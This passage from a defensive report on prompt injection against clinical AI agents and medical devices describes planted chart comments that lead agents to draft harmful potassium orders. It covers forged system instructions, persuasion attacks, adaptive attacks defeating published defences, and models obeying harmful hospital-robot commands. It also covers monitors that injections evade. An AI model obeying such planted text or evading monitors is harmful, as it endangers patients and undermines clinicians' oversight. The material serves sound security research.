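Li and colleagues built a simulator with virtual patients, meals, exercise, illness, sensors and pumps. Each task lasted 72 simulated hours. The agent made a decision every hour, plus up to six more per day in response to events such as alarms. It could give a dose, change the pump's background rate, suspend the pump, request a finger-prick test, give carbohydrate or wait. Before commands reached the pump, software rejected any that broke the device's dose limits or came too soon after the previous dose.

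The score runs from 0 to 100. Half of it depends on how long glucose stays between 4 and 8 mmol/L, 35% on avoiding lows and 15% on steadiness. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent scored 73.5, compared with 71.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source program that doses insulin by fixed rules. The other four models scored between 66.3 and 70.6. At least one current language model therefore seems able to roughly match a good conventional controller in this simulation.

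For prompt injection, a smaller experiment is more informative. The agent in the main tests received sensor readings, pump data and its own records, but no written reports from the patient. Li and colleagues then took two scenarios and added first the time and size of each meal, and then free-text reports, such as meal plans and descriptions of coming events. These are the scores with hourly decisions:

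| Scenario | Device data only | With meal data | With free text as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin leaking where it enters the body | 55.2 | 60.1 | 98.4 |
| Exercise of varying intensity | 82.1 | 96.3 | 97.9 |

Free text added 38 points in the leak scenario, probably because it helped the agent identify why the insulin wasn't working, but less than 2 in the exercise scenario. Each score comes from a single run, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but a 38-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

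The result gives developers a strong reason to let such an agent read people's written reports, but it also means those reports can greatly change how much insulin the agent gives. Someone who could alter them, such as a relative with the patient's phone, would have a way to influence the pump. How often a hostile report would work is unknown, because the experiment included only truthful ones.

The agent also kept a personal record of how each patient responded to food, activity and insulin. Li and colleagues cleared the conversation every day but could carry the record over. In six week-long runs, keeping the record raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4, and adding a daily review with a plan raised the score to 78.7. A false note in this record would be like the false chart entry on a smaller scale, but could cause harm more directly. Starting a new conversation wouldn't remove the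 note, and it could affect doses for days.

Two of the individual cases support opposite conclusions. In one, a nine-year-old girl's glucose sensor showed about 94 mg/dL when her glucose was dangerously low. The agent requested a finger-prick test, which measured 50 mg/dL, and gave carbohydrate. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of the time with the agent, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS. An agent that can request an independent measurement may therefore handle falsified data better than a program that relies on its sensor alone.

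In the other case, a teenage girl's insulin leaked repeatedly. The agent replaced the faulty part once, after almost 13 hours. When the leak came back, the agent attributed her high glucose to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 doses over the three days, and the pump software rejected only one, for coming too soon. Her glucose never fell too low, because so much of the insulin leaked. If the insulin had been reaching her body and the readings had been falsely high, the same permitted doses could have been fatal.

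### Insulin doses behind a fixed safety layer

Sarkar's system, LLM-T1D, has a narrower input. It receives glucose readings, recent insulin and similar data under fixed labels, with no free-text report from the patient, so an attacker has very little room to insert an instruction. Sarkar first trained a conventional program by trial and error on simulated patients, then trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to imitate the program's doses and explain them.

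The model has no direct access to the pump. In Sarkar's notation, the pump delivers

$$u_t=\mathcal{S}(\hat a_t,\,s_t;\,\psi)$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the dose the model proposes, $s_t$ is the recent data and ψ is the set of limits for that patient. The safety layer $\mathcal{S}$ is ordinary software. It reduces a dose that would leave too much active insulin in the body, and it blocks extra insulin when glucose is already near the low range and falling fast. A separate check looks for contradictions, such as a large dose with an explanation saying that glucose is dropping. In that case the pump returns to a low preset rate and alerts a person.

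An instruction that reaches the model can change the dose $\hat a_t$, but the safety layer still checks that dose against the true readings. False readings change $s_t$, so the model and the safety layer both use wrong data.

Sarkar tested LLM-T1D in a simulator on ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, each in 100 randomised 24-hour scenarios. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for some animal trials. She compared LLM-T1D, which received no meal announcements, with standard therapy, in which the patient announces each meal and sometimes misjudges its carbohydrate content.

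| | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Rate of catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, LLM-T1D with Llama | 73.5% | 1.60% |
| Adults, standard therapy | 69.8% | 0.35% |
| Adolescents, LLM-T1D with Llama | 64.3% | 1.48% |
| Adolescents, standard therapy | 70.2% | 0.00% |

A catastrophic failure means glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL. Sarkar emphasises that the language models failed less often than the program they imitated, which had rates of 2.79% and 4.93%. But among adults, LLM-T1D failed more than four times as often as standard therapy, even with its safety layer running and nobody attacking it. The lack of meal announcements may explain much of this, but the claim that the architecture makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations" is still too strong if readers take it to mean that the patient is safe. Sarkar describes the work as pre-clinical and leaves tests with corrupted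 inputs for later.

### Ventilator settings

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, the settings are a compromise because pressure that improves the oxygen supply can also injure the lungs.

VentAgent takes 24 measurements and chooses six ventilator settings, including the oxygen level, the breathing rate and the size of each breath. Hao and colleagues ran it for 24 simulated hours, and it made a decision every 30 minutes. One agent interprets the measurements, others propose settings or criticise the proposals, and a coordinator decides. Another agent audits each stage and can force a correction. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

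In the severe cases, the virtual patients' blood became dangerously acidic 8.0% of the time under VentAgent, compared with 28.1% when the same model simply reasoned step by step and 36.6% when it worked from a few examples. The division of labour clearly helped. The main results don't support the abstract's claim that VentAgent also has an advantage over conventional and trial-and-error controllers, because they compare it only with other ways of prompting the same model.

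The audit agent intervened more as the patients got sicker, correcting up to 11.5% of the plans in severe cases. This helps against random mistakes but is less reassuring against injection, because text that fools one copy of GPT-4o-mini might well fool another. But the measurements in this design are numbers, so an attacker would have more success falsifying a value than hiding an instruction.

Hao and colleagues describe VentAgent as decision support for a clinician and write that any clinical use would need hardware limits, such as pressure valves, that override the software. They plan to try it next on a mechanical test lung.

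### Harmful commands to a hospital robot

The robot study is the only one of the four with an adversary. Nakao and Takemoto wrote 270 harmful commands in nine categories, such as abusing a patient, stealing supplies, manipulating a medical device and delaying an emergency response. One of the commands for delaying an emergency response tells the robot to ignore a sounding alarm panel, so it directly tests alarm suppression.

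Each of 72 models received a description of a patient room and a list of 11 robot skills, then one command. A mock server acknowledged whatever action the model chose. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

On average, the models violated at least one principle in 54.4% of cases, with a range from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with public weights. Newer and larger models tended to do better. Medical training made no significant difference, and the violation rate fell in only seven of 14 medically trained models. Models with low violation rates did not in general refuse more of the harmless commands, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

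In most model families, commands to manipulate devices or delay an emergency response worked more often than commands to steal or break things. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that agents order one unnecessary test more readily than twenty. But some of the device commands are ambiguous. For example, a nurse might legitimately give the robot the command to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine immediately. The benchmark counts compliance as a violation because the change is unauthorised, but little in the command's wording indicates this to the model.

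The commands also came from the user, not from a chart or a message. Models often give a user's words more weight than retrieved text, so they might follow injected commands less often. But these were plain requests, and an attacker could add a false clinical reason that makes models more likely to comply. The benchmark is good evidence that many models would misuse a device if someone with a user's authority told them to, but it doesn't measure how often an injected command would have the same effect.

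### False data in AI devices already on the market

The devices in these studies were simulated, but the FDA has cleared many real ones that contain older kinds of machine learning. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, looked for ways to feed false data to five of them:

- d-Nav, which recommends insulin doses from a patient's glucose history
- ABMD, which measures bone density on CT scans
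- IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina
- KIDScore D3, which helps clinics select embryos
- Oxehealth Vital Signs, which measures pulse and breathing from video

What their title calls "false data injection" is data falsification, for example of a glucose reading or an image.

SAMD is a software tool that extracts the technologies named in a device's documents, such as Wi-Fi or an operating system, and searches a public database for known security flaws in each one. GPT-4o then selects the flaws that could let someone alter the device's data and writes a scenario for each, from the attacker's first access to the effect on the patient.

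For the five devices, the tool retrieved 165 flaws and selected 57. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed 36 as relevant. Fourteen of the 36 had no patch, and three of those were critical. Two other language models judged the resulting scenarios, and the average accuracy was 95.3%. This average gives each device equal weight, although IDx-DR accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios and had the lowest accuracy, at 76.5%. Across all scenarios, 32 of 36 (89%) were correct.

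Nobody attacked a device in this study. The flaws are in technologies that the documents mention or in products that work with the device, so a hospital's installation may not contain them or may have other protection against them. The 36 flaws are leads for a manufacturer to investigate rather than proven ways to harm a patient.

Some of the analysis also applies to prompt injection. Hospitals and patients often assemble these systems from several companies' products after purchase, so no single manufacturer sees the whole path from sensor to decision. The same would be true of an agent connected to a laboratory, an EHR and a pump. Kearns points out that ordinary data tampering can lead to prompt injection when software builds prompts from the data.

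The effects differ more. An image classifier such as IDx-DR can give a wrong grade, but it cannot follow written instructions or email a record, while an agent with the right tools can do both. An injection may also need no software flaw, since anyone can write a letter that contains instructions. A search of a vulnerability database would therefore miss many of the routes that matter most for an agent, and a manufacturer that fixed all 36 flaws would still have to deal with those routes.

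### Whether device injection is only hypothetical

A sceptic can make a good case that prompt injection into a medical device is hypothetical. There is no well-known instance of it, and the four studies were simulations without planted text. In a hospital that follows NIST's design, an agent cannot connect directly to a pump. The systems that read only numbers would also be hard to inject.

People are already building AI systems to control medical devices. Sarkar intends to replay real patients' data, then run the system in the background without letting it dose, and then hold supervised trials. Li and colleagues want an agent to practise on a simulation of a particular person before it assists that person. Their simulated pumps take some of their limits from AndroidAPS, an open-source app that people already use to control their own insulin pumps. A determined hobbyist may therefore find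 it fairly easy to move from the simulator to a real pump, and a patient at home has no pharmacist or nurse to check each dose.

This evidence shows that the opportunity for an attack is getting closer, but not how often an attack would succeed. The best available guide to the success rate is how similar models have behaved in other tasks, where they often followed planted instructions. There is no obvious reason why connecting a model to a pump would make it more resistant. Some models refuse harmful physical commands more reliably than others, but the robot study suggests that they are least reliable when a command sounds medically plausible.

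Injection into devices can therefore fairly be called hypothetical in late 2026, but that is a poor reason to delay testing it. Li and colleagues have released their code, and their simulator already accepts free-text reports. Researchers could put hostile text in those reports and measure the effect on the virtual patients' glucose, without risk to anyone.

The argument matters less for Ann Example, because the attack on her doesn't need a device tool. If her physician signs the potassium order and the hospital's pumps accept settings from the EHR, the injected text will have changed a device setting through the normal ordering process.

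## Design measures that limit what injected text can do

A hospital has several ways to protect Ann Example's infusion from a planted comment. It can make the model less likely to follow the comment, give the agent too little access to do much harm, or have ordinary software refuse a dangerous order. Measures that depend on the model's behaviour are usually the easiest to add, but they are the least reliable because an attacker can keep rewording the text until a version works.

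### Warnings, markers, training and detectors

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt warning that the record may contain instructions the model should ignore. Developers can also repeat the clinician's task after the record, or put markers around untrusted text. Microsoft calls its technique for isolating untrusted text "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Another option is a detector, a separate program, often a small language model, that searches the text for injected instructions. Developers can also train the main model to follow only instructions from trusted sources.

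Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested defences of all these kinds on 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They ended each patient's record with a passage that argued for a wrong answer. Two of the eight attacks gave the model an instruction, and the other six used persuasion, for example by citing an invented study. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen one.

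The results below are for MDAgents, a research system that assigns harder cases to a team of model agents, which discuss the case before answering.

| Defence | Attack success with Qwen3.8-27B | Attack success with Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
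| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection | Not applicable | 54.7% |

With Llama, warnings and markers made almost no difference. The detectors helped more, but PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel flag the whole record, and a flagged record gets no answer. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a clinic could do so by setting off the detector. Meta-SecAlign reduced successful attacks only slightly, and accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

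Having several agents discuss the case was not a reliable defence either, because they all read the same planted text. Attacks on Llama succeeded more often in the multi-agent framework MDAgents (60.9%) than when the model worked alone (52.2%).

The main weakness of these defences is that they look for instructions, so they can miss false claims. When Sakib and colleagues picked the best existing defence for each attack, those defences stopped both attacks that gave instructions. But a note claiming that a team of specialists agreed with the wrong answer still worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. A comment claiming that Ann's kidney specialists had agreed on potassium would therefore be harder to stop than one ordering the agent to prescribe it.

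### Injection scores of current models

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. But the test also uses GPT-Red, so the score may partly reflect training against the same attacker.

Tests by outsiders give less favorable results. The security company Gray Swan plants instructions in material that agents read while they write code, use tools or operate a computer, then estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. OpenAI reports such results for its own models, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for several companies' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*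 and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describe a public tracker that Gray Swan has since launched with newer models.

| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
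| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, presumably because the attacks or the set-up differed. Comparing Astra's 8.5% directly with Opus 5's 2.0% is therefore risky.

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts. If the attempts were independent, the fifteen-attempt rate would be about 3.0% (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The successful attacks therefore probably cluster in a few scenarios where the model is unusually weak, and an attacker who found one of those would succeed much more often than average.

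In the tracker's results, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable. This is a drawback for hospitals, because running such a model on their own computers is an obvious way to keep patient data in-house.

The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. Attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat, which cited the company's system card. A hospital that builds its own agent on the same model may not get those safeguards. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be almost 3%.

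These scores are also of little use for judging the case of Ann's potassium. In the tests that OpenAI describes, the attacker wanted to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money, which are all outside-task manipulations. A low score is decent evidence that an agent would not email Ann's record to a stranger, but much weaker evidence that it would ignore a plausible clinical comment.

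Attackers can also study a defence before they attack it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with 12 published defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 90% for most. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which sell models and have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. Newer models may resist such attacks better, and a patient with a portal account is unlikely to put in this much effort. But a hospital should treat a low published attack success rate as a measure of protection only against attacks that already exist.

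### Checking clinical judgments against the patient's findings

When a model had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model, as a separate question, whether the patient's findings supported the passage. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. They built a defence on this result, which works as follows:

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
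2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model judges each interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge.
4. The software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again.

In Ann's case, a comment that she needs potassium should fail in step 3 because her result is 5.6. "Suggest repeat" should pass because the haemolysed specimen supports it.

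In MDAgents, the defence reduced attack success from 26.8% to 3.7% with Qwen and from 60.9% to 7.4% with Llama. Accuracy without an attack changed by at most half a percentage point. The defence did much better than any in the table, but it is less effective against a persistent attacker. In a test of 100 cases, an attacker who saw each answer and could rewrite the injected text up to five times succeeded 27% to 35% of the time, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

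It also worked less well when the system wrote a recommendation instead of choosing from a list. On *MPIB*'s attacks through documents, the share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%. An agent's drafting of an order is more like writing a recommendation than answering an exam question.

The defence costs only about $2 per 1,000 records, although real charts are longer than exam questions and would probably cost more to check. It can also remove a lot of useful information. On the hardest set of questions, adding a true note raised MDAgents' accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence in place. The checking model keeps only the notes it can confirm, so it tends to discard expert advice on the questions where that advice would help most. It could discard a cardiologist's letter about an unusual case for the same reason.

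The defence does not check whether the observations are accurate. If someone changed Ann's result to 2.6, a false recommendation for potassium would look well supported. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge this and say that altered laboratory values have to be checked at the data source.

### Reading the model's internal state

An injection can also produce an answer that looks normal, such as a fluent summary that omits a cancer. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, looked for signs of the attack in the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it wrote its answer. A program called the verbalizer turned these numbers into plain-language descriptions, and a second language model judged whether the descriptions showed an injection. The second model never saw the patient's record, so the planted text could not reach it directly.

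The main tests used Google's Gemma-3-27B and 50 de-identified discharge summaries. The attacker tried to make the model leave out diagnoses or favour particular drugs. The planted text was either a note posing as hospital policy or a forged system instruction that imitated the model's formatting.

| Goal | Form of the planted text | Flagged from the internal state | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
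| Leave out diagnoses | False policy note | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Leave out diagnoses | Forged system instruction | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Favour particular drugs | False policy note | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Favour particular drugs | Forged system instruction | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The monitor's impressive results for omissions also held for Llama-3.3-70B, where it caught 49 and 50 of 50. The last row is worrying because all 50 attacks made the model recommend the attacker's drug and the monitor caught only 7. With Llama, it flagged the equivalent attack no more often than it flagged clean records (6 of 50 in both cases). A planted comment that makes an agent add a potassium order is more like these drug recommendation attacks than like an omission.

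False alarms could also be a problem at a hospital's scale. With Gemma, the monitor flagged 1 of the 50 clean records in each task, a false-alarm rate of 2%. If a hospital ran 10,000 records through it and ten contained an injection, that rate would produce about 200 false alarms and at most ten true ones, so at most about one alarm in 20 would be a real attack. The actual rate could be well above or below 2%, since 50 records are too few to estimate it precisely.

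The monitor needs access to the model's activations, which a hospital normally has only if it runs the model itself. It also has to produce a description for every token of the answer, which takes a lot of computation. Hauke and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade the monitor, which they describe as the strongest test still to be done.

### Design patterns that restrict the agent

The alternative is to assume that some planted text will fool the model and to design the system to limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The clinical examples here are not from the paper.

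1. Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A portal assistant could use this to show a patient's next appointment or open a prescription request.
2. Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and it cannot change the list afterwards. If the plan is to fetch Ann's potassium result and write a summary, a comment cannot add an email to it, but it can still distort the summary.
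3. Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no. Other software combines the answers. A malicious referral letter can then misrepresent itself, but it cannot affect how the system reads the next letter.
4. Dual LLM: one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second reads the text but has no tools. The reader's answer goes into a labelled slot. The model with tools can pass the label to a tool without seeing what is in the slot, and ordinary software fills in the content when the tool runs.
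5. Code-then-execute: the model writes a complete program for the task before it sees any data. The program can call tools and can send untrusted text to models without tools.
6. Context minimisation: the software removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original wording once it has become a database query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to both of their medical case studies, a chatbot for medication leaflets and one for diagnosis.

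The action selector gives the strongest protection, but it cannot be used to review laboratory results because the agent has to read them. The other patterns let more information through and leave more room for an attack on the content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which an injection in a calendar can change everything an email says, though not who receives it.

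### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It implements code-then-execute and adds a check on where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later work that builds on it, explains why separating the models isn't enough: an attacker may still be able to alter the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. CaMeL runs a task like this:

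1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model cannot send instructions back to the privileged one.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
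5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose Ann's doctor asks the agent to review her potassium and draft any order she needs. The hospital's policy could reject a medication order if any part of it came from a comment. A planted comment that named a drug and a dose might fool the quarantined model, but the values the model extracted would still be tagged as coming from the comment, so the policy would reject the order.

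This is an advantage over a list of permitted tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible-looking message, whereas a check on the data's origin can block that message. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system that also controls how information flows through an agent.

CaMeL's guarantees depend on policies, and a hospital would need someone to write one for every tool. It is also difficult to prove in advance where information will go in CaMeL's Python plans, because Python decides many things only while a program is running, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

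The larger drawback is that the system becomes less useful. The privileged model has to write its plan before the chart is read, but much clinical work involves reading something and then deciding what to look at next. If a doctor says "carry out the cardiologist's recommendations", the right actions depend on what the cardiologist's letter says. A strict system would have to refuse or come back to the doctor with a list of proposed steps. A system that let the letter determine the plan could carry out the request, but it would also be vulnerable to a forged letter.

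### A reader for laboratory messages

The dual-LLM pattern suits HL7 messages well because most of each message is already structured. Ordinary software can read the patient number, test code, value and unit without any language model. Only the comment needs one. A reader without tools could turn Ann's message into this:

```
{
  "patient": "884213",
  "test": "2823-3",
  "value": 5.6,
  "unit": "mmol/L",
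  "specimen_problem": "haemolysed",
  "repeat_suggested": true,
  "needs_human_reading": false
}
```

Conventional code fills in the first four fields, and the reader fills in the last three. The specimen problem must be one of five values: none, haemolysed, clotted, too little blood, or other. The remaining two fields must be true or false. Software rejects anything else, including extra fields and free text. A second component, which has the tools, receives these fields but never sees the comment.

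Even if a planted comment completely controls the reader, the reader can produce only 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 different outputs, none of which is a potassium order, an email address or another patient's number. Kearns's results somewhat support this approach, since his redesign did better where another agent had first structured the material.

The attacker can still do harm with those 20 outputs. If a patient's potassium is dangerously high, a comment that falsely reports haemolysis could make the second component order a repeat test instead of raising the alarm. The hospital could prevent this with a rule that alerts a clinician to any very high value, whatever the comment says. The reader must also take no part in reporting the value, or a comment could make it report 5.6 as 2.6.

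Some useful information won't fit into the fields. For example, a technician might write that the blood came from an arm with a drip in it, which can make the result meaningless. The reader should mark this as "other" and send it to a person. If that happens with one comment in 50, the design saves a lot of work, but if it happens with every third comment, staff may as well read them all. Radiology reports are a worse fit because the text itself is the result. The simulated insulin agent in *DiabAgent* benefited from free-text reports about leaking insulin. With a narrow design, it would have lost most of that benefit unless a developer had thought to add a field for leaks.

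### Narrow permissions and one-patient sessions

The FHIR server can enforce limits that don't depend on how the agent works. Many servers use SMART on FHIR, a standard for giving applications access to clinical data that describes each permission with a short code. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` lets an application read and search one patient's observations. Ann's agent needs that permission, and it also needs to read her medication orders and draft new ones. It doesn't need to delete anything, change her laboratory results or read her psychiatric notes.

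Drafting is harder to restrict than reading. In FHIR, draft and active orders are the same type of resource with different statuses, so a general permission to create medication orders may cover both. The hospital's server, or a gateway in front of it, should therefore reject any order from the agent that isn't a draft. The gateway could also limit which drugs the agent may draft. Excluding intravenous potassium would protect Ann completely from this route, but doctors would have to write those orders themselves.

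The agent should also have its own identity on the server instead of using the doctor's login, so that the hospital's logs show whether the agent or the doctor acted.

A one-patient session lets the agent open only the chart it is working on, and ends when the task does. If the agent tried to follow an instruction in one patient's chart to copy another patient's record, the server would refuse the request. The session also has to start without notes the agent saved while working on other patients' charts, because shared memory would carry planted text from one chart to the next.

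An agent confined to Ann's chart cannot do some valuable work, such as finding every patient on the ward with high potassium. The hospital could run one session per patient and have ordinary software combine the answers, as in the map-reduce pattern. That works for simple questions, but less well for tasks that require comparing patients in detail, such as deciding who should get the last bed in intensive care.

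Narrow permissions probably give the most protection for the effort of the measures in this section, since hospitals already know how to manage them and they work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. But as in Kearns's redesign, they don't prevent harmful uses of the actions the agent needs for its job.

### Signed messages

A digital signature lets a recipient check who signed a message and whether anyone has changed it since. Unlike an encrypted link, a signature from the laboratory's software could reveal changes that the interface engine's administrator made to Ann's result.

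Signing messages is difficult because interface engines routinely change them. Converting a result from HL7 v2 to FHIR would break a signature on the original text. The hospital would have to keep the signed original with the converted copy and compare the two, or have the engine sign its own output, which would require everyone to trust the engine again.

A signature proves where a message came from but not that its contents are true, so a dishonest technician's comment would still have a valid signature. But if the signature identified the technician, or at least the laboratory, other software could decide what the comment is allowed to influence. For example, the hospital could let a signed laboratory comment prompt a repeat test and give an unsigned one no influence. Faxed letters and portal messages would mostly remain unsigned, so signatures would help more with laboratory results than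 with correspondence.

### Limits in the pump

An infusion pump applies the dose limits in its drug library without reading the chart, so text injected into a chart comment cannot change them. This protection works only if the agent cannot access the server that distributes the library. Otherwise, injected text could cause the agent to raise the limits.

The limits also depend on correct information about the fluid. A pump controls how much liquid it delivers and calculates the dose from the concentration that staff or the EHR provide. If the potassium in the bag is twice as concentrated as the pump's software assumes, the patient receives twice the displayed dose. Sarkar's safety layer for LLM-T1D likewise depends on accurate glucose readings.

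### Ann Example's order under three checks

Suppose the hospital's pumps refuse to give potassium faster than 20 mmol per hour, and an ordinary order is for 10 mmol per hour. These are example figures, since each hospital's pharmacists set the real ones. A second rule, in the software that handles orders, allows intravenous potassium only if a result from the past six hours is below 3.5 mmol/L, the bottom of the laboratory's normal range. A third check requires another measurement that doesn't pass through the same systems. Together, they permit an order only if

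$$r\le 20\ \text{mmol/h},\qquad K_{\text{record}}<3.5,\qquad K_{\text{independent}}<3.5$$

where r is the rate, K_record is the recent result in the EHR and K_independent is the separate measurement, both in mmol/L.

| Situation | Rate cap | Rule on the recorded result | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's potassium is 2.6, and the order is for 100 mmol per hour | Stops it | Passes it | Passes it |
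| Ann's potassium is 5.6, and the order is for 10 mmol per hour | Passes it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The same, but someone has changed Ann's result to 2.6 | Passes it | Passes it | Stops it |
| The patient's potassium is 2.6, and the order is for 10 mmol per hour | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |

The rate cap catches the tenfold dose, but a careful attacker would simply choose a normal one.

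The rule on the recorded result stops that dose in Ann's case. It has to read the result directly from the record, because a planted comment could make the agent supply a false number with the order. The rule should run in the ordering software, since the pump normally has no access to blood results.

The rule fails if the result itself is falsified. To catch a false result, someone has to take another sample, measure it by a separate route, for example on an analyser near the bedside, and read the value from its screen. Sending the second sample to the same laboratory would help against a single altered message, but an intruder who controls the link could alter both results.

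An extra measurement takes time that a patient with dangerously low potassium may not have. The hospital could require one only when the recorded result differs sharply from the previous one or doesn't fit the patient's condition. An attacker could try to avoid triggering the extra measurement by keeping the false result plausible, but that would make it harder to turn a high result into a low one.

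The rule on the recorded result would also block some good treatment. Doctors treating diabetic ketoacidosis often give potassium while the patient's potassium level is still normal, because insulin will soon lower it. The hospital would need an exception for these patients. It should depend on recent glucose and ketone results rather than on a written diagnosis alone, which an attacker could plant.

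## Whether clinicians and automated checkers catch a bad action

Fixed rules can stop a potassium order that contradicts a patient's latest result, but no hospital can write a rule for every bad order. For the rest, hospitals mostly rely on clinicians to review and approve the actions an agent drafts. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) calls this "draft-and-queue" and uses it to define a class of clinical agents.

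The argument that review makes such an agent safe has four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the action itself.
2. The reviewer has evidence that the attacker did not shape.
3. The reviewer has the time and skill to judge the action.
4. The reviewer rejects the action if it is wrong.

If all four hold, a planted comment can waste a doctor's time but cannot get Ann a drug she shouldn't have, though a single failure is enough for the attack to succeed.

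### What the reviewer sees

A physician who signs an order in the EHR normally sees the drug, dose and route. This review doesn't cover actions that need no signature, such as saving a note to the agent's memory or marking an alert as unimportant. It also fails if the clinician reads only the agent's final message, which can hide a harmful action, as happened in Chen and colleagues' tests.

A clinician's signature on a long note is weaker evidence of review than a signature on a single order. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes. In 565 notes, they found 618 errors that two AI models tried and failed to refute. Two clinicians checked small samples of these errors and upheld 32 of 33. A clinician signs every note, but the audit doesn't show how many of the errors the clinician would have removed. Of the 618 errors, 23.1% were omissions,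 which a clinician can't spot by reading the note alone.

Clinicians catch some fabricated details. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one error, and a physician can easily check whether a patient has a splint.

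### Why the agent's own summary is weak evidence

If the planted comment makes the agent draft a potassium order for Ann, it can also make the agent write "potassium low, replacement needed" above the order. The order and the summary then agree because the same comment produced both, so the physician can infer almost nothing about Ann's potassium level from their agreement.

AI summaries can also mislead without an attack. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI chart summaries. The comments were mostly positive, but when physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when it was moderate.

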